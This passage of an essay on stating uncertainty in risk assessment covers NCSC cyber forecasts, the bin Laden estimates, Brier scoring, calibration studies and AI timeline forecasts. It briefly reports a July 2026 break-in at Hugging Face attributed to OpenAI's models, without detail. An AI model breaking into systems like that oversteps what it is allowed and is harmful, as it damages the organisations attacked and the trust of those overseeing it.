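The main judgement lost its precision on the day of publication. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, kept the words "highly likely". But the headline of ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) presented the attacks as certain, and its summary said "likely", which is one band lower. The headline of the NCSC's own announcement, *Cyber chief*, says the UK is "facing" such attacks within two years. Caveats were similarly lost from the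 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, though the NCSC's original judgement was easy to find. A number would fit in a headline and be harder to drop by accident.

Even an exact probability is of limited use if the event is vague. The judgement doesn't specify whether "by 2028" includes that year, whether a failed attack counts, or how much of the malware AI must have written. Two people could agree on 85% and still disagree in 2029 about whether the event had happened.

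An older judgement shows why a likelihood needs a confidence rating beside it. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC called the development of fully automated, advanced cyberattacks "unlikely" before 2027 and expected that skilled people would still be needed. It is debatable whether the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 was the kind of attack the agency meant. Even if it was, the judgement may have been reasonable, because events with a 30% chance happen almost one time in three.

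The NCSC warned at the start of that assessment that the field was changing fast and that technical surprise was likely. But it didn't rate its confidence in individual judgements, so readers couldn't tell which ones a surprise was most likely to overturn. If it had given the automation judgement a low rating, power station operators would have known not to rely on it.

### What Obama heard about the compound

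In the spring of 2011, the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send in special forces, and his advisers gave him very different odds that bin Laden was there. Accounts vary a little, but the leader of the CIA's team reportedly put the chance at 95%, others at about 80%, the agency's deputy director at 60%, and one sceptical reviewer at 40%. Obama concluded that the odds were about 50–50.

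The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015) that participants in this discussion confused the chance that bin Laden was there with the quality of the evidence. An adviser who remembered Iraq might have said 60% instead of 80% to signal that the evidence was circumstantial, and a listener couldn't have known that was the reason. Disagreement among advisers was also a poor reason to fall back on 50%. The simple average of the four figures is about 69%, and the advisers had all seen much the same intelligence.

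Bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound, but one outcome can't show that 95% was the right estimate, because someone who says 95% about everything will also be right sometimes.

Friedman and Zeckhauser connect confidence with the decision to wait. Obama needed the likelihood to judge whether a raid was worth the danger, and he needed to know how much the estimate might change to judge whether to postpone it and collect more intelligence. AI developers face the same choice. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to release a model, holding it back was the better choice if the chance of danger was above about 4.8%. Suppose that two assessors both say 10%:

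| | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger now | 10% | 10% |
| After a good result in the next test | 8% | 2.4% |
| After a bad result in the next test | 12% | 47% |
| Could the test change the decision? | No | Yes |

The first assessor has high confidence in the 10% and the second has low confidence, but an executive who hears only "10%" cannot tell the two cases apart. The developer should hold both models for now, and only the second model needs another test. Stopping without that test could be premature closure.

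The official ratings give only a rough idea of this difference, because "moderate confidence" is itself vague. The second assessor could do better by writing that the chance is 10% and that another week of testing could move it to anywhere between 2% and 47%. The American rule allows that sentence because it contains no confidence level.

### Scoring the forecasters

A stated probability can be scored once the outcome is known, usually with the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question, this is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

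Take a forecaster who says 90% ten times and is right six times. The average score is:

0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33

Another forecaster, who says 60% about the same ten events, averages:

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

Saying 50% every time would score 0.25, so the first forecaster did worse than someone who claimed to know nothing.

The score also rewards honesty. If an event really has probability *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is:

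q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is the same whatever the forecaster says, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating to sound decisive, or hedging to avoid blame, therefore makes the expected score worse. Where colleagues admire decisiveness, this helps offset the pressure to exaggerate, provided someone looks at the scores.

### Underconfident analysts, overconfident officials

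In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and their probabilities were close to how often the events occurred. When the probabilities were off, it was mostly because the analysts were underconfident, especially on harder forecasts and those that mattered more to policy. Their greater underconfidence on the more important forecasts fits Kruglanski's view that fear of a serious mistake makes people slower to commit themselves.

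Friedman found nearly the opposite in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). He collected more than 60,000 judgements from almost 2,000 national security officials from NATO countries and their partners. The great majority were overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true less than 60% of the time, roughly the same as for the first forecaster in the worked example. A very short training exercise noticeably improved their judgements.

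The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. The Canadian analysts worked on their own subjects, chose what to forecast and had managers who reviewed their drafts. Friedman's officials answered quick questions on a wide range of topics. AI assessors resemble the Canadians in having time, expertise and colleagues, but they work in a younger field, where past patterns may not continue, and they rarely learn whether they were right. It would be rash to assume that they are as well calibrated as the Canadians, and a developer could easily test whether they are.

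Suppose assessors write down ten checkable predictions before each launch, such as whether outsiders will find a way past the main safeguards within 30 days, or whether the company will have to correct a published test result. If the developer launches every two months, that makes 60 predictions a year. If the assessors gave 20 of those a 90% chance of coming true, about 18 should. If only 12 did, the assessors would almost certainly be overconfident, because a well-calibrated group would do that badly less than once in 2,000 tries (assuming the predictions were independent).

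### Words against numbers

Experiments support Kent's suspicion that a glossary isn't enough. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from IPCC climate reports. The IPCC gives phrases such as "very likely" official meanings, but readers tended to interpret them as closer to 50% than intended, even with a guide to the terms. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning. The NCSC could easily do the same, since a range adds only a few characters.

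In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Zeckhauser gave national security professionals descriptions of possible operations, with the chances of success in words or in numbers. People who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering further information. This contradicts a common worry that numbers make a shaky judgement look scientific and encourage people to act on it.

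But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, particularly among the least accurate. This suggests that a company should train and score its assessors before reporting their percentages, and that it shouldn't give every assessor's number the same weight.

Nobody appears to have tested whether numbers or confidence ratings change decisions about AI models. Participants in these studies also read short passages rather than a 200-page system card.

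### One vague claim, rewritten

In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC wrote that "there is a risk" that developers rushing to lead the market will put fast releases ahead of security. The yardstick doesn't include the phrase "there is a risk". In a notice about the assessment, the NCSC wrote that developers "will almost certainly" put speed first, which would mean a probability of at least 95%. A reader can't tell whether the agency's view was much firmer than the assessment suggests or the notice exaggerated it.

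The following version is an illustration of what the agency could have written. It isn't the agency's view, and the probability is invented.

| Part | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | It is likely (55–75%) that by the end of 2027 at least one of the five largest AI developers will launch a product with a serious security flaw that its own staff had reported beforehand. |
| Confidence | Low. |
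| Main reasons | Developers compete on release dates, and OpenAI has reportedly cut the time for safety tests. But a breach would lose a developer customers, and developers rarely publish what their security staff advised. |
| What would change it | Audits showing that developers usually fix reported flaws before launch would lower the estimate. A leaked warning that managers had overruled would raise it, or settle the question. |

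The original sentence could refer to one careless company or the whole industry, this year or eventually. Writing the new one means deciding who, what and when, and colleagues who agreed that "there is a risk" might find that they disagree about all three. This takes longer, but it reveals the kind of disagreement that Kent discovered only by accident.

However, the new claim is narrower than the old one, and developers could neglect security in ways it doesn't cover. It may also be hard to settle, since a warning that managers ignored could stay secret. An assessor would need several such claims to replace one broad sentence, so it makes sense to do this only for claims that a decision depends on.

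### A change of mind with numbers on it

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

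Anyone can see that this change is large, and roughly how large. When Anthropic raised its rating of one risk from "very low" to "low", readers learned the direction of the change but had to guess its size.

Numbers also let outsiders ask whether the new evidence justifies the change. Suppose one author had moved from 25% to 60% (invented figures). The odds would have risen from 1:3 to 3:2, a factor of 4.5. By Bayes' rule, that author must think the new evidence is 4.5 times as probable if such AI arrives in 2027 as if it doesn't. The group's main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Such estimates are uncertain, as METR's wide range for Anthropic showed. A critic could argue that evidence this imprecise justifies only doubling the odds, which would have raised the 25% to 40%.

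The forecast about beating top experts also has a date, so people can score it at the start of 2028. A forecast of 65% will score 0.12 if the event has happened and 0.42 if it hasn't, and the scores are reversed for a forecast of 35%. Scorers should include the group's older forecasts. Otherwise a forecaster could revise every few months, be right in the end and avoid any penalty for having been wrong until then.

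### How earlier forecasts about AI turned out

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and *superforecasters*, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, estimated various risks and the speed of AI progress. In 2025, the institute scored the questions whose deadlines had passed. Both groups had underestimated the speed of AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists had given 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

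On this question the superforecasters score 0.95 and the specialists 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. Neither group could have learned how wrong it was if it had only used a phrase like "a remote chance". One question is weak evidence of skill, and several questions about AI benchmarks aren't independent, since faster progress than expected makes all of them come out the same way. But a developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability in its next model should worry that good forecasters with no product to sell were far too sure that an ability would not arrive.

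### Is 60% too precise?

A former American analyst argues in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that the official scale's seven bands are too many. The writer has edited thousands of assessments and says only a tiny percentage used the scale, partly because colleagues waste time debating whether something is likely or very likely. The writer thinks four broad categories would be easier to use and more accurate.

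The point about use is strong, because a scale that analysts ignore improves nothing. The point about accuracy is weaker. The writer complains that analysts have to think in steps of five percentage points, but most of the American bands are 15 to 25 points wide. There is also evidence against broader categories. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to seven official-style categories. This made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy, so at least some people can make finer distinctions than the official scale allows.

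Those forecasters answered questions that were settled within months, and they got regular feedback. An AI risk assessor who writes 63% probably can't justify the 3. The solution is to write "55 to 70%" or "about 60%" rather than a vague word, which wouldn't improve the underlying judgement.

For catastrophic risks, the official scales are too coarse. "Remote chance" covers both 4% and 0.01%. A company could reasonably accept a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that it should never accept at one in 25. The survey in which Anthropic's lowest option was "under 50%" was even coarser. AI assessors need extra categories at the bottom, such as below one in 100 and below one in 1,000, even if they often have to admit they can't choose between them.

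### Dangers too rare to score

Scoring works badly at that end of the scale. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance and a forecaster says 1%, which is ten times too high. By the formula above, the expected penalty is (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, which is too small to notice. We would learn little from even 100 independent questions of this kind. The chance that none of the events happens is about 90% if each has a 0.1% chance and 37% if each has a 1% chance, so a record with no events favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 2.5, and for human extinction there can't be a record at all.

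In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count similar cases, but there are no earlier cases similar to extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from theory, but there is no such theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which can earn trust through a good record, but no record is possible here. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor see more value in forecasts of particular AI milestones.

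Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these estimates haven't been shown to be as reliable as weather forecasts. But a government that ignores them still has to choose, and its choice implies some view of the danger. The disagreement between the specialists and the superforecasters matters only for some policies. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of extinction is above 0.1%, both groups' estimates support it, and nobody needs to decide who is right. If another is worth taking only above 1%, only the specialists' estimate supports it. A government that adopted or rejected the second precaution based on one group's estimate would be relying on something it can't check, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor warn against.

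Assessors can score forecasts of some steps toward a catastrophe, such as whether a new model will pass a virology test or whether attackers will steal a model this year. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views of the long-term risks, so the scores couldn't show whose views on extinction to believe. Poor scores could still show that an assessor's arguments about next year are unreliable, which is a reason for caution about that assessor's arguments about 2100.

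If the NCSC's warning leads power companies to repair their systems and no attack follows, its forecast will look like a false alarm. Assessors can partly avoid this by forecasting things the warning won't affect, such as what a model will be able to do in a controlled test. They can also make the forecast conditional, as in "if operators change nothing".

### When the number ends the inquiry

A percentage can satisfy the wish for an answer just as well as a yes or no. An executive who asks whether a model is dangerous and hears "4%" may stop asking questions without learning whether the figure came from a long study or someone's quick impression. The experiment in which numbers made readers more interested in further information is evidence against this concern, but its participants weren't about to launch a product, as an executive might be.

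A known cut-off makes biased ratings more likely. If everybody knows that the company holds back models with an estimated risk above 5%, an assessor who wants the launch to go ahead has a reason to write 4%. Specific closure, the desire for a particular answer, would then bias the number instead of the wording. Scoring many predictions can expose this habit, but not in time for any one launch. It would help to collect estimates privately from several people before they discuss the case, and to show the decision-maker the whole spread, because a range from 1% to 30% is much harder to mistake for a finished answer than an average of 8%.

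The assessor should also state when the estimate needs to be revised. For example, they could write "about 4%, low confidence, to be revised when the laboratory trial ends in March or if anyone gets past the filters before then", and name the person responsible for revising it.
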